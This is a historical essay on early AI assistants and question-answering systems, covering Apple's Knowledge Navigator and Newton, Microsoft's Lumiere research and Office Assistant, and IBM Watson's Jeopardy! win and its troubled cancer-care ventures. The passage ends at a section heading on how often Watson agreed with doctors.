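In 1987 Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, gave a speech on computers in education at a conference called Educom. His staff made a five-minute film, *Knowledge Navigator*, to go with it, one of its scriptwriters recalls in *Making Knowledge Navigator* (Dubberly, 2024). In the film, a professor uses a tablet-style computer to work with a colleague at another university. Software agents talk to their owners and handle research and calendars, and the professor's agent is called Phil (Willison, 2024, *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video*). A blog post by Microsoft's speech team, *Apple's 1987 Knowledge Navigator*, joked that the computer's voice sounded just like a real person's and surely was.

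Apple's staff wrote both sides of the conversation in the 1987 Knowledge Navigator video, so Phil, the on-screen assistant, could not misunderstand anything. Teknowledge's Wine Advisor also showed its technology in a good light, but it was a working program, and a sceptical visitor could have tested it with awkward input.

*The Knowledge Navigator* (2017) quotes Sculley as saying he wanted to persuade people "that we were not at the end of creativity in computing". He was confident that faster chips would make intelligent assistants possible. Nobody seems to have asked viewers what the film led them to expect, so the evidence comes from its makers. Dubberly Design Office recalls that it started a discussion inside and outside Apple about what computers should be like, and encouraged employees to believe that the company was "inventing the future". A viewer could reasonably have concluded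 that Apple was some way towards building Phil. In 2024 Willison remarked on how close the latest AI demonstrations were getting to the film. Sculley was broadly right about where computers were going, but the film was a very poor guide to what Apple could sell six years later.

### How the Newton read handwriting

Sculley also coined the phrase "personal digital assistant" for the Newton, according to Cult of Mac. The first model, the MessagePad, went on sale in August 1993. Apple's *Newton MessagePad ad* (1993) called it "as simple as a piece of paper" and promised that "Newton learns about you to help you more".

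The owner wrote on the screen with a plastic stylus. The Register (2007) gives the example of writing "Dinner with Laura tomorrow" and tapping a button marked Assist. The Newton would then open a meeting form with the next day's date and the Laura whose details the owner had last looked up. The Newton could do this small part of what Phil did in the film, but only if it read the sentence correctly.

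The Newton tried to match each handwritten word to a 10,000-word dictionary. If it guessed wrong, the owner could tap the word for a list of alternatives or type it on an on-screen keyboard. Magid (1993), in *Apple’s Newton MessagePad It’s Hardly as Smart as Its Namesake*, called this the most advanced handwriting recognition in any handheld device. It got 40% to 60% of Magid's own words right. People who had practised for 10 to 15 days reported 75% to 99%. After many hours of use in a week, one owner was still at 80% and took six minutes to enter Magid's name and address.

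At 80% accuracy per word, a ten-word note has about an 11% chance of containing no mistakes, if errors are independent (0.8¹⁰). Magid concluded that the Newton was "worth watching" but, for most people, not worth buying.

Because the Newton matched whole words, its errors were also conspicuous. It could replace a badly written word, or one missing from its dictionary, with a completely different word and turn the sentence into nonsense. The newspaper cartoon *Doonesbury* made fun of this for a week, and *The Simpsons* joked about it too. People who had never used a Newton could understand these jokes, whereas a bad rule in an expert system might embarrass only one department.

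### Why better recognition did not rescue it

Six weeks after the launch, *The Birth of a Platform*, an editorial in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, called the handwriting recognition a serious but not fundamental flaw. This proved correct in December 1995, when Apple shipped a new recogniser for printed letters with a different design by its own researchers.

The new program first grouped the pen strokes into possible letters in several ways, because the strokes of a "d" can also be read as a "c" and an "l", which would turn "dog" into "clog". A neural network, a program that learns from examples, then estimated how likely each group was to be each letter. Finally, the program searched for the most probable sequence, using dictionaries as a guide without limiting the results to words in them. The dictionaries mattered a great deal because even people could identify only about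 90% of the letters in Apple's samples when they saw each one alone. At that rate, they would get every letter right in only about 59% of five-letter words (0.9⁵).

Users commonly reported that the new recogniser got 97% to 98% of words right, though complete beginners could still get as few as 80%. At 97% to 98%, a ten-word note has a 74% to 82% chance of having no errors. The program's mistakes were often in a single letter, so the owner could still read the word. Apple was confident enough to hide a cartoon by the creator of *Doonesbury* in the new software.

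The product still failed, and Apple stopped making Newtons in 1998. The Mac Observer's *Remembering 1993* attributes the failure to the first model's reputation, which outlasted the fault that caused it. The Computer History Museum's *Newton MessagePad* lists the high price alongside the poor recognition. Magid had found prices starting at $799. Apple was offering a model for $499 by the following spring, but that was still a lot for a diary and notepad.

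A rival, the Palm Pilot, made handwriting recognition easier by reading one character at a time. The Register describes this method as harder to learn but more accurate. Apple had advertised a machine that would adapt to its users, but Palm Pilot users had to adapt to the device.

Sales figures do not show how much the jokes mattered. MacSurfer calls 50,000 sales in the first four months poor, while TahawulTech cites the same number in three months as evidence of popularity. At the starting price, 50,000 machines would bring in about $40 million. Sculley had promised a source of revenue to match the Macintosh, so sales were poor by the maker's own forecast. Reputation, price and competition all hurt sales, and there is no way to tell from one product which hurt them most.

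### Lumiere: estimating whether someone needs help

Microsoft Office had so many features that customers could not find them. Steven Sinofsky, who led the design of Office 97, writes in his online memoir *Hardcore Software* that customers asked for features the product already had. Most workplaces had one person who had mastered the software and helped everyone else. Microsoft wanted the program itself to provide that help.

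Microsoft's research division had been working since 1993 on software that could infer what help a user needed, in a project called Lumière. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998), in *The Lumière Project*, report that they first tested whether people could do this. Volunteers worked on spreadsheets, believing that an experimental program was advising them, while human experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed the advice.

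The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they found it difficult and were usually unsure. Their bad advice did harm because people took it seriously. A volunteer would drop the task and try the feature the expert had mentioned. The expert would take this as a sign that the guess was correct and give more bad advice. The experts learned to offer help less often and to say "if you are trying to do x".

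The studies also showed which actions suggest that someone is stuck, such as pausing after a burst of activity, searching through several menus, or undoing what they just did. Lumiere combined these clues in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. David Heckerman, who had criticized MYCIN's certainty factors, was on the team.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person working in Excel would welcome help at 10% of moments. People who want help pause 60% of the time, and people who don't want it pause 20% of the time. Lumiere's estimate after a pause would be:

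(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.25

In every 1,000 moments there would be 240 pauses, and the person would want help in 60 of them, or 25%. People search through several menus 50% of the time when they want help and 10% of the time when they don't. If the person also does this, 30 of the 60 pauses remain, along with 18 of the other 180, so the probability that the person wants help rises to 30 ÷ 48, or 62.5%.

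This simple version treats the two clues as independent once we know whether the person wants help. The real network also included the person's expertise, the difficulty of the task and the chance that somebody had merely distracted them. Clues counted for less as they aged.

The program then had to determine whether 62.5% was enough to justify an interruption. At that level, three in every eight offers of help would be unwelcome. If an unwelcome offer does twice as much harm as a welcome one does good, the program should offer help only above 67%. The team experimented with weighing harms and benefits like this, but mainly let users set the threshold. Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* describes a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". Advice appeared in a small window that did not interrupt typing and, if ignored, disappeared after a short apology.

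### What Microsoft left out

Microsoft shipped the Office Assistant in January 1997. Most of what Lumiere did to avoid annoying people was missing.

| | Lumiere prototype for Excel | Office Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals per program, in less depth |
| The user's skill | Remembered between sessions | Ignored |
| Actions considered | Combinations over time | A few simple, recent ones |
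| Typed questions | Combined with recent actions | Analysed separately |
| Unrequested help | When the probability passed the user's threshold | Simple rules |

Horvitz and colleagues state that the Office Assistant used its estimates of what people needed only when they asked for help. The Office team used a separate set of rules to make the character pop up with tips. Horvitz writes that when the researchers heard of this plan, they worried it would distract people.

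The most notorious of these rules in effect offered help with writing a letter whenever someone started a document with "Dear" and a name and pressed return. Sinofsky calls this "the mistake". The opening is strong evidence that someone is writing a letter, but almost no evidence that they need help. Lumiere's designers kept a person's goals separate from their needs for this reason. Anyone who accepted the offer got a complicated series of forms, most of which went unused.

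Sinofsky recalls being hurt when a Microsoft researcher told *The Economist* that the Assistant had failed because Office did not use enough of the research. He thinks the AI of the time was inadequate because there were too many commands to choose from. Nobody seems to have tested the two designs against each other, and Lumiere's results came from a prototype that handled 40 problems in one program. Still, Office could have included a slider, or a window that went away by itself, without any advance in AI.

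### Why people disliked the paperclip

Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997) collected complaints from internet discussion groups a few months after the launch. People called the character "pesky" and "abysmally cheerful", and one pointed out that anybody who clicks on "Help" is already irritated. Microsoft had promised in its publicity that the Assistant would anticipate users' needs, but Horvitz told Salon that it used keywords to guess what people were asking, and that its periodic tips were essentially random. Salon argued that users expect more from a program that uses ordinary speech and claims to understand them, so they are more annoyed when it fails.

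Sinofsky replied that the complainers were not typical and that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive. He had some grounds for this, since Microsoft had tested the character in several countries and testers praised it more than people would now believe. But technical users often wanted to turn it off at once, and Bill Gates used to act out a clown popping up while he was trying to make a chart. Sales figures cannot show who was right, because the Assistant came free with Office.

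Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, later interviewed Word users for a thesis. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reports that he concluded an assistant should leave people feeling in control and follow human etiquette, and that the paperclip did neither. He also found that some users thought it helpful and entertaining.

In *Be Quiet?*, Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko tested whether people object to advice simply because they didn't ask for it. They gave 49 students an unfamiliar text editor and a printed manual, an assistant that answered questions, or an assistant that also volunteered suggestions. A hidden person operated both assistants. Of the 15 students who received suggestions, 12 liked them. But all the students who used an assistant already knew Microsoft's paperclip, and their opinions of it were "decidedly negative".

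Bad timing and bad advice therefore probably did more harm than the interruptions themselves. However, the hidden operator knew exactly which changes the students had to make, which Lumiere's experts had struggled to work out. Even with this near-perfect help, the students were no faster than with the manual. They took about 14.5 minutes with either assistant and 13.4 with the manual, a difference that could be due to chance.

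### Advertising its removal

In April 2001 Microsoft (2001) announced that the paperclip would be off by default in its next release, Office XP. A product manager said Office was now so easy to use that the character was "no longer necessary, or useful". Microsoft joked that the paperclip was looking for another job and built a web campaign around the change. A photograph in Newcomb (2019), *Microsoft Revived and Killed Clippy*, shows Gates and Amazon's Jeff Bezos saying goodbye to "Clippy" in front of the press at the New York launch.

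Dyck (2001), in *Microsoft Gives Clippy the Ax*, found it stunning that Microsoft was promoting the removal of the Assistant, which it had sold as a major advance four years earlier. Microsoft said in the announcement that better software had made the Assistant obsolete, but did not say it had failed. Sinofsky was franker in a later company blog post, *More about learning from the past*, writing that the press had "nearly universally panned" it, though fan letters were still arriving.

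The experiment with the text editor also gives some idea of how long such a reputation lasts. Of the 18 students whose assistant only answered questions, just four liked the idea of one that volunteered suggestions. Xiao and colleagues suspected that memories of the paperclip had put the others off. Most of the students who received good suggestions liked them, so the bad reputation was easy to overcome once people tried something better. But those students had to try it as part of the experiment, while people who had laughed at the first Newton would have had to spend several hundred dollars to find out that later models could read handwriting.

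## How Watson won Jeopardy!, 2007–2011

IBM built its quiz machine, Watson, around an estimate of the probability that its best answer was right, and Watson did not buzz in if that probability was too low. Microsoft's Office Assistant, by contrast, offered help without first estimating whether the user wanted it.

An IBM vice-president got the idea for Watson in a restaurant in 2004, when the people around him rushed to a television to watch Ken Jennings, who was in the middle of winning 74 games of *Jeopardy!* in a row. David Ferrucci told this story in a talk that Gianchandani (2011) wrote up in *Watson's Lead Developer*. IBM also wanted a successor to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and hoped the new one would be more relevant to its customers' work.

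### The quiz and why it was hard

In *Jeopardy!* the host reads out a clue and three contestants race to press a button for the right to answer. A correct answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and gives the others a chance. Each game has three "Daily Doubles", clues that only the player who picked them can answer, after placing a bet. In the last round, Final Jeopardy, the players must all write down a bet after seeing only the category, and then answer the clue.

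Jeopardy! clues can ask about almost anything, often indirectly. Category names are sometimes puns, such as "tutu much" for ballet. In *Building Watson* (2010), Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues examined 20,000 past clues and found 2,500 different words for the type of answer wanted, from "country" to "maneuver". The 200 most common covered less than half the sample. Nobody could write expert-system rules for all this variety, and looking up the answer in a database worked for fewer than 2% of clues.

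IBM and the show agreed to leave out clues that depended on pictures or sound, and those that needed spoken instructions.

### One clue, step by step

IBM called the software DeepQA. A slide presentation by Ferrucci (2010), also titled *Building Watson*, follows a $600 clue on cell division. The clue mentions that mitosis splits the nucleus, then continues, "cytokinesis splits this liquid cushioning the nucleus". The answer is cytoplasm.

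The program parses the clue's grammar and looks for the words that the answer would replace, here "this liquid". The noun gives the type of answer needed.

Several search programs then looked for candidate answers in text that IBM had loaded in advance, because Watson had no internet connection during play. For this clue they produced organelle, vacuole, cytoplasm, plasma, mitochondria and blood, among others. Watson usually generated several hundred candidates, and the right answer was among the top 250 for about 85% of clues. The later steps could not find the right answer for the rest, because they only chose among the candidates. A quick filter cut the list to about 100.

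Watson put each candidate answer back into the clue and searched again for supporting passages, and more than 50 scoring programs then rated those passages. One of these programs checked whether the candidate was the right type of thing. It did badly at first when checking for a liquid, scoring plasma 0.7 and cytoplasm only 0.2. Cytoplasm's score rose because a passage described it as a fluid surrounding the nucleus, and Watson had learned from large amounts of text that a fluid can be a liquid.

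Other scorers compared grammar or dates. For a clue about the man who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, counting matching words cannot separate Ford from Nixon, because a passage saying that Ford pardoned Nixon contains both names. A scorer that compares grammar can pick Nixon because he is the object of "pardoned". For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, a date check eliminated Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

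Watson used past clues with known answers to learn how much weight to give each scorer. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that only two scorers matter. Cytoplasm gets 0.2 for type and 0.9 for supporting passages, while plasma gets 0.7 and 0.3. Cytoplasm wins by 0.725 to 0.4 if passages carry three-quarters of the weight, but plasma wins by 0.6 to 0.375 if type does. Training favours the weights that would have produced more correct answers to the past clues. It also lets Watson convert the winning score into a confidence, an estimate of how often answers with similar scores are correct.

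Watson buzzed when its confidence in an answer was above a threshold. At 80% confidence, answering a $600 clue gains $360 on average (0.8 × 600 − 0.2 × 600), and the break-even point is 50%. Watson raised its threshold when it was ahead and lowered it when it was behind. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) gives an extreme case. On the last clue before Final Jeopardy, a player with slightly less than half the leader's score may have to buzz however low their confidence, because otherwise the leader can no longer lose.

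No single evidence scorer was essential to Watson. Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013), in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, tested the final system on 3,508 clues it had never seen. It answered 71.1% correctly, compared with 50.0% when all the evidence scorers were removed. Removing any one scorer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Precision, and IBM's progress

Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right. A system can raise it a great deal by skipping the questions it would probably get wrong. Ferrucci and colleagues compare two hypothetical systems that would each get 40 of 100 questions right if they answered all of them. One has perfect confidence estimates, so when it answers only 50 questions, they include all 40 it can get right, and its precision is 80%. The other cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, so its precision stays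 at 40% however few it answers.

IBM wanted Watson to answer about 70% of the clues with more than 80% precision, within three seconds. Past winners had typically answered 40% to 50% of a game's clues with 85% to 95% precision, and Jennings had averaged 62% of clues with 92% precision. The human shares of clues answered include only those on which the player buzzed in first, whereas Watson had no opponents in these tests, so the comparison exaggerates how far the 70% target exceeded human performance.

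| Date | System | Share of clues answered | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2006 | IBM's earlier question-answering program | 100% | 13% |
| December 2006 | The same, on its most confident answers | 5% | 47% |
| End of 2008 | DeepQA | 70% | about 70% |
| End of 2009 | DeepQA | 70% | about 85% |

The team spent much of 2007 trying to fit published methods into the earlier program, with little success. It adopted the DeepQA design only in the last quarter of that year, and after that it tested each change on thousands of clues the researchers had never looked at. By 2010 Ferrucci and colleagues were reporting that progress had slowed, because the remaining problems were either very hard or affected few clues.

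The 2008 version of Watson took two hours to answer one question on a single processor. Most of the work could be split into pieces that ran at the same time, so IBM spread it over 2,880 processor cores in 90 servers. Two hours divided by 2,880 is 2.5 seconds, and the machine took two to six seconds.

### The match

Watson first played more than 100 practice games in a replica studio at IBM's research centre. Tesauro and colleagues report that it won 47 of 73 against typical contestants and, after improvements, 39 of 55 against people who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's Tournament of Champions. It still lost about three in ten games against these stronger players.

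Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter at the same centre on 14 January 2011, in front of IBM executives and major clients, as Ferrucci (2013) recalls. The show broadcast the match's two games over three evenings in February.

| Running total | Watson | Jennings | Rutter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First evening | $5,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Second evening (end of game one) | $35,734 | $4,800 | $10,400 |
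| Third evening (final) | $77,147 | $24,000 | $21,600 |

Watson won by a wide margin, but the match tested buzzer speed and strategy as well as the ability to answer questions. Markoff (2011) reported in the New York Times article *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* that Watson could press the button within 10 milliseconds when it was highly confident. In one round it buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues, and Jennings and Rutter must have known many of those answers. Both said the speed was not necessarily unfair, and good human players gain time by anticipating the signal. In IBM's simulations, Watson won 50% of games with simple rules for betting and choosing clues, and 70% with its full strategy and the same knowledge. IBM's researchers also conceded to Markoff that Jennings might have kept the match open until the final clue if he had found one more Daily Double.

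### Why Watson said Toronto

Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game. In the category "U.S. Cities", the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago, and Watson answered "What is Toronto?????"

Watson's top three answers were Toronto at 14% confidence, Chicago at 11% and Omaha at 10%. On an ordinary clue it would have stayed silent and nobody would have seen the error, but Final Jeopardy required an answer.

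Watson gave the category little weight as evidence because it had learned from past games that categories often don't describe the answer. The team had tried strict filters. After Watson repeatedly failed to name a month in a category about months, Ferrucci had the team require one of the twelve months as the answer. The filter then ruled out "Ramadan" on a clue about the ninth month of the Muslim calendar. An expert system with a rule that the answer must be a U.S. city could not have answered "Toronto", but the same kind of rule for months would have made it miss "Ramadan". According to Northwestern University, Ferrucci said Watson would have answered "Chicago" if the clue itself had asked "What U.S. city".

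DeepQA had no absolute requirements for an answer. In the quiz, this lost Watson the $947 it had bet. A hospital needs some absolute requirements, such as never giving patients a drug they are allergic to.

Watson's small bet can't have depended on its 14% confidence in its answer, because players bet before they see the clue. Its lead over Rutter, $36,681 to $5,400, was reason enough to bet cautiously. Some reporters misread the bet, and Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2* quoted *New Scientist*'s explanation that Watson had bet so little because it was unsure of its answer.

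### What the quiz supplied and other work does not

*Jeopardy!* gave Watson short, complete questions, each with one accepted answer. Markoff cited its answer of "narcolepsy" to a clue about a sleep disorder that makes people nod off while standing up as evidence of its "facility with medical diagnosis". That clue is close to a dictionary definition. A doctor diagnosing narcolepsy usually starts with a tired patient and has to work out which questions to ask. IBM's first medical test had the same limitation, because the team ran the *Jeopardy!* version of Watson on 188 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz for physicians. Ferrucci's slides list moving from specific questions to "rich, incomplete problem scenarios", such as a whole medical record, among the changes Watson needed.

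Jeopardy! also draws mostly on facts that don't change, such as the date of Nixon's pardon. In an early experiment, IBM's stored text contained the answers to more than 90% of a sample of clues. Treatments and product manuals do change, as Digital found with XCON, and no library contains a particular patient's blood test results.

Everything from the scorers' weights to the confidence estimates also depended on thousands of old clues with official answers. Medicine has few such collections. Even MYCIN's eight expert judges had split evenly over whether penicillin alone was enough for one patient. A technical help desk's records of solved problems resemble those clues much more closely, and help desks were one of the uses IBM had in mind.

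IBM did show that DeepQA could adapt. In 2008 the team tried it on questions from TREC, a series of research competitions, and it got about 35% right. After the team added a few components and retrained it on TREC questions, it got more than 60%, whereas programs designed for TREC had scored below 50%. But TREC, like Jeopardy!, had factual questions, a fixed collection of documents and known answers, so the result is weak evidence that DeepQA could adapt to work that lacks them.

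A quiz player can stay silent without penalty. A system that answers 70% of questions with 85% precision gets about 60 of every 100 right and about 10 wrong, and leaves 30 unanswered, which is championship play. A hospital or a help desk would need someone to handle the 30, which are probably the hardest, and someone to check the other 70, because nobody knows which 10 are wrong. Popular Science's *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) made a similar point, that 80% confidence is enough for a bet but leaves a one-in-five chance of a wrong diagnosis. It reported that the medical version would therefore list the less likely answers too.

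### What people said the win showed

Before the broadcast, IBM and the show described the goal in a press release as a system that "rivals a human's ability to answer questions" in ordinary language (carried by ABC7 Chicago as *IBM's 'Watson' computer competes on 'Jeopardy!'*, 2011). The day after the final, IBM announced medical collaborations with Nuance, Columbia University and the University of Maryland. Katharine Frase of IBM Research called the win "just the beginning of a journey" (eWeek, *IBM's Watson Win Poses Questions on What Is Next*).

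Much of the press treated the match as a contest between humans and machines. The Los Angeles Times' *'Jeopardy!' challenge, Day 2* (2011) had the headline "Watson annihilates weak humans". History of Information quotes another Markoff article, which predicted that virtually any job answering questions and taking orders by telephone "will soon be at risk". Yet Watson had not held a conversation or even listened to its opponents, and it once repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given. PBS (2011) told viewers that programmers had taught the computer to "get" human jokes. But on a clue joking that a villain would be easier to catch "if you'd just name him", Watson ranked Harry Potter first and Voldemort, the correct answer, second.

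That example comes from a 2011 blog post in The New Atlantis, which dismissed Watson as search-engine technology with some basic language processing added. Brown and colleagues' figures suggest this was about half right. Search and question analysis alone would have answered 50% of clues correctly, and weighing the evidence added 21 percentage points.

Edward Feigenbaum, who had co-founded two of the expert-system companies, was more impressed. "Cast your mind back 20 years and who would have thought this was possible?" he said in Markoff's report. Markoff called the match a vindication for a field that had been a laughing stock in the 1980s.

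Watson's builders were more careful in print than IBM's publicity. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the challenge did not cover every aspect of question answering, and that a few games were not a statistically meaningful measure of Watson's ability. After the Toronto error, Ferrucci told Markoff, "We failed to deeply understand what was going on there." A year after the match, he wrote on Fox News's website that moving Watson from the quiz to doctors' offices would take some time and that it "could never replace a doctor". He still called the move an imperative, and the health insurer WellPoint was already using Watson in a pilot.

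## Watson in cancer care, 2011–2022

By 2012, the year after the quiz match, IBM was working with two of the most respected cancer hospitals in the United States. IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York developed Watson for Oncology, a treatment adviser that IBM later sold around the world. IBM's project with MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, the Oncology Expert Advisor, never got past pilot tests. The two projects seem to have gone wrong for different reasons, and IBM insisted that they were separate, though critics of Watson often treat them as one failure.

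### From a patient's record to green, orange and red

Watson for Oncology first needed the facts of a case, such as the type and stage of the cancer. Rob Merkel, who ran IBM's cancer business, told the trade magazine MM+M that the program could find some of these in doctors' notes. If a note mentioned that a breast cancer patient's sister had had a mastectomy, he said, the program would register a family history even though the word "family" did not appear. If a nurse and a laboratory recorded different sizes for the same tumour, it would check which figure was newer and point out the conflict. Where a hospital had not linked the program to its records, staff typed in the details, which took a nurse at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida about 90 minutes a week.

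The nurse then clicked a button marked "Ask Watson", and the program sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), orange (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It also searched the medical literature and attached studies to support its advice.

Watson's search of the medical literature had no influence on its treatment advice, according to STAT's 2017 investigation in Scientific American. When Watson played *Jeopardy!*, the passages it found helped it choose an answer. In the cancer product, doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided in advance what to recommend for patients with particular characteristics, and the search then added studies as background reading.

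This design could produce odd results. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes asked Watson about a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Watson would recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy that Kang normally used only when the cancer had spread there, and support the recommendation with a study of patients whose cancer had done so. Kang could not find out why Watson had chosen the drug, whereas MYCIN could at least display the rules behind its advice.

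The New York doctors trained the program one cancer at a time, in meetings with IBM's engineers. STAT's reporters sat in on a session about bladder cancer, where three oncologists had to decide what Watson should recommend when six rounds of chemotherapy had failed. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The group considered more chemotherapy combined with radiation, but the radiation specialist said they did not have a trial to support every decision. They gave the treatments colour ratings anyway and moved on to the next scenario.

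This work was slow, like the interviews with specialists that had made expert systems so expensive. By September 2017 it had taken nearly six years to cover seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said that the guidelines for all metastatic lung cancer patients had recently changed within a week, and that the system could not change that quickly.

### Hypothetical cases and one hospital's preferences

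In July 2018 STAT published a second investigation, based on internal IBM documents and summarised in Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). According to one document, engineers had compiled the training cases, which did not come from real patients, and one or two doctors had supplied the recommended treatments. This presumably means one or two doctors for each cancer, since a couple of dozen took part overall.

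Memorial Sloan Kettering gave a sensible reason for using invented patients. It said it had started with real records, but that IBM had decided synthetic cases would work better because old records reflect old standards of care. A patient treated in 2010, for example, could not have received a drug approved in 2015. However, STAT reported that IBM was still claiming to have used data from real patients.

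Even perfect invented cases would have limited what the program could learn. Suppose 60% of patients with a type of lung cancer survive two years on drug A and 70% on drug B, but the doctors training the program prefer A. The program will colour A green however many cases they add. A program trained on patients' outcomes might detect B's advantage, but it could also be wrong if doctors had mostly given B to healthier patients. Doctors would have been right to distrust the finding until a trial had tested it. A 2019 feature reposted by the blogger chhsu135 (2019) similarly says that medicine's standards of evidence would treat a pattern found in medical records as a mere correlation.

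Andrew Seidman, one of the program's New York trainers, called Memorial Sloan Kettering's influence on it "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that the hospital's doctors had long experience that was the next best thing to randomised trials, and that doctors who rarely saw a particular cancer ought to have access to that experience. This is a reasonable case for the product, but only as a way to buy the hospital's opinion.

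Hospitals in other countries did not always want Watson. A Danish centre dropped the project after its doctors mostly disagreed with the advice, and its director complained that the program gave too much weight to American studies. Korean researchers reported that their national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer and could adapt Watson to them, but its doctors saw little point in a program that repeated what they had just taught it.

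### The Oncology Expert Advisor

IBM and MD Anderson signed their first contract in June 2012. It was worth $2.4 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM’s AI Ambitions* (2017), and the first version of the Watson system was to advise on a single group of blood disorders.

MD Anderson planned to use Watson for much more than ranking treatments. In October 2013 it announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer" (MD Anderson, 2013). The adviser would build a profile of each patient from notes and test results and match patients automatically to clinical trials. Researchers would also use it to work out why some patients responded to a drug and others did not. At the press conference, a leukaemia specialist demonstrated the system with 25,000 cases loaded and stressed that doctors would make the final decision (Texas Tribune, 2013). The next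 month, MD Anderson told patients in *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013) that its doctors would soon be using the system.

CIO reports that the project expanded to five more kinds of leukaemia after eight months and to lung cancer two years later, and that the partners extended IBM's contract 12 times. In 2016 MD Anderson moved to a new medical records system, which Watson could not read. IBM ended its support that September, when the adviser was still not in clinical use.

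By then MD Anderson had spent about $62 million. It had paid IBM about $39 million, roughly 16 times the $2.4 million value of the first contract. Most of the rest, $21 million to $23 million depending on the report, went to the consultancy PwC for a business plan and for connecting databases. People often compare the full $62 million with the first contract, which exaggerates how much IBM's charges grew.

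The University of Texas System, which runs MD Anderson, published an audit in January 2017. The auditors found that the hospital had awarded most of the work without competitive bids and had paid invoices whether or not contractors had delivered what they promised. According to MacSurfer, some fees were just below the amount that would have required approval from the university's governing board. The hospital had also spent donations before receiving them, which left the project $11.59 million in deficit.

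The auditors had reviewed only contracts, purchasing and compliance with the rules, and they wrote that their findings should not be taken as an opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities. In a statement quoted in *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017), IBM called the project a success and said MD Anderson could probably have deployed it if it had chosen to. But the auditors recorded that IBM had agreed the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use", so any deployment would have needed much more work.

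There is a little evidence about how well the adviser performed. Staff told the auditors that it was nearly 90% accurate in an internal test on lung cancer. *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes this figure as agreement with experts. Testing could not have resumed without an update to the adviser's information on drugs and trials.

Lynda Chin, who led the project until 2015, told Xconomy that it was "a success technically" and that the auditors had been wrong to treat an experiment as an ordinary computing project. She had a reputation to defend, as did her husband, the hospital's president, who resigned soon after the audit. But she later told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records, with their abbreviations, errors and shorthand, had proved much harder than anyone expected.

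Chin called the shortage of data the real showstopper. A hospital might have records of 10,000 lung cancer patients, which she thought too few. The arithmetic supports her. Matching patients on just ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether they smoke or carry a certain mutation, would create 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible groups. If the 10,000 patients were spread evenly, each group would have about ten people, too few to tell whether a drug worked or the patients improved by chance.

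MIT Technology Review concluded that MD Anderson's internal struggles over management and money were mainly to blame. These struggles are the best-documented cause, but the auditors examined nothing else. Chin's account suggests that a well-run project would have avoided the scandal but still fallen far short of what the hospital announced in 2013.

### What IBM claimed and what it had

IBM needed a new source of growth. By September 2017 its revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2014 that Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, had told colleagues in 2013 that she hoped Watson would bring in $10 billion a year within a decade. The company regarded health care as a $200 billion market, employed 7,000 people in its Watson health division, and paid $2.6 billion for Truven, a firm with data on 100 million patients. It promoted Watson in television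 advertisements with Serena Williams, Bob Dylan and Jon Hamm.

Rometty made perhaps the boldest claim at an IBM symposium in May 2015, when she predicted that "every decision mankind makes" would one day draw on a system like Watson. Bio-IT World's *IBM Announces Watson Genomic Analytics; Collaborations with 14 Cancer Centers* (2015) reported the speech. Her prediction cannot yet be proved wrong, but IBM was also selling a product when she made it.

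| Date | Public claim | The product at that date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2013 | An IBM manager says Watson "learns and grows like humans do" | A leukaemia prototype that MD Anderson was demonstrating |
| November 2013 | MD Anderson's doctors will use its adviser "soon" | The same prototype, which never reached clinical use |
| May 2015 | Systems like Watson will inform every human decision | Watson for Oncology newly on sale; the MD Anderson adviser still in development after three years |
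| September 2017 | The head of Watson Health says "the sheer amount of data" removes bias | Recommendations that came entirely from one hospital's doctors |

IBM later said that Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, had been talking about Watson in general. This ambiguity was a recurring problem, because a statement could be true of one Watson product but false of the one a hospital was buying.

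Some customers misunderstood what Watson did. The head of chest cancer treatment at Jupiter wrongly told patients that asking Watson was like getting "a worldwide consultation". Robert Garrett, the chief executive of a group of New Jersey hospitals that used a version of the product, mistakenly believed it contained information on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best.

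Press coverage helped raise expectations for Watson. Science-Based Medicine, a blog that criticises weak medical claims, cited headlines such as "The future of health care could be elementary with Watson" and said that readers at the time could hardly have doubted that cancer care was about to change permanently.

### How often Watson agreed with doctors

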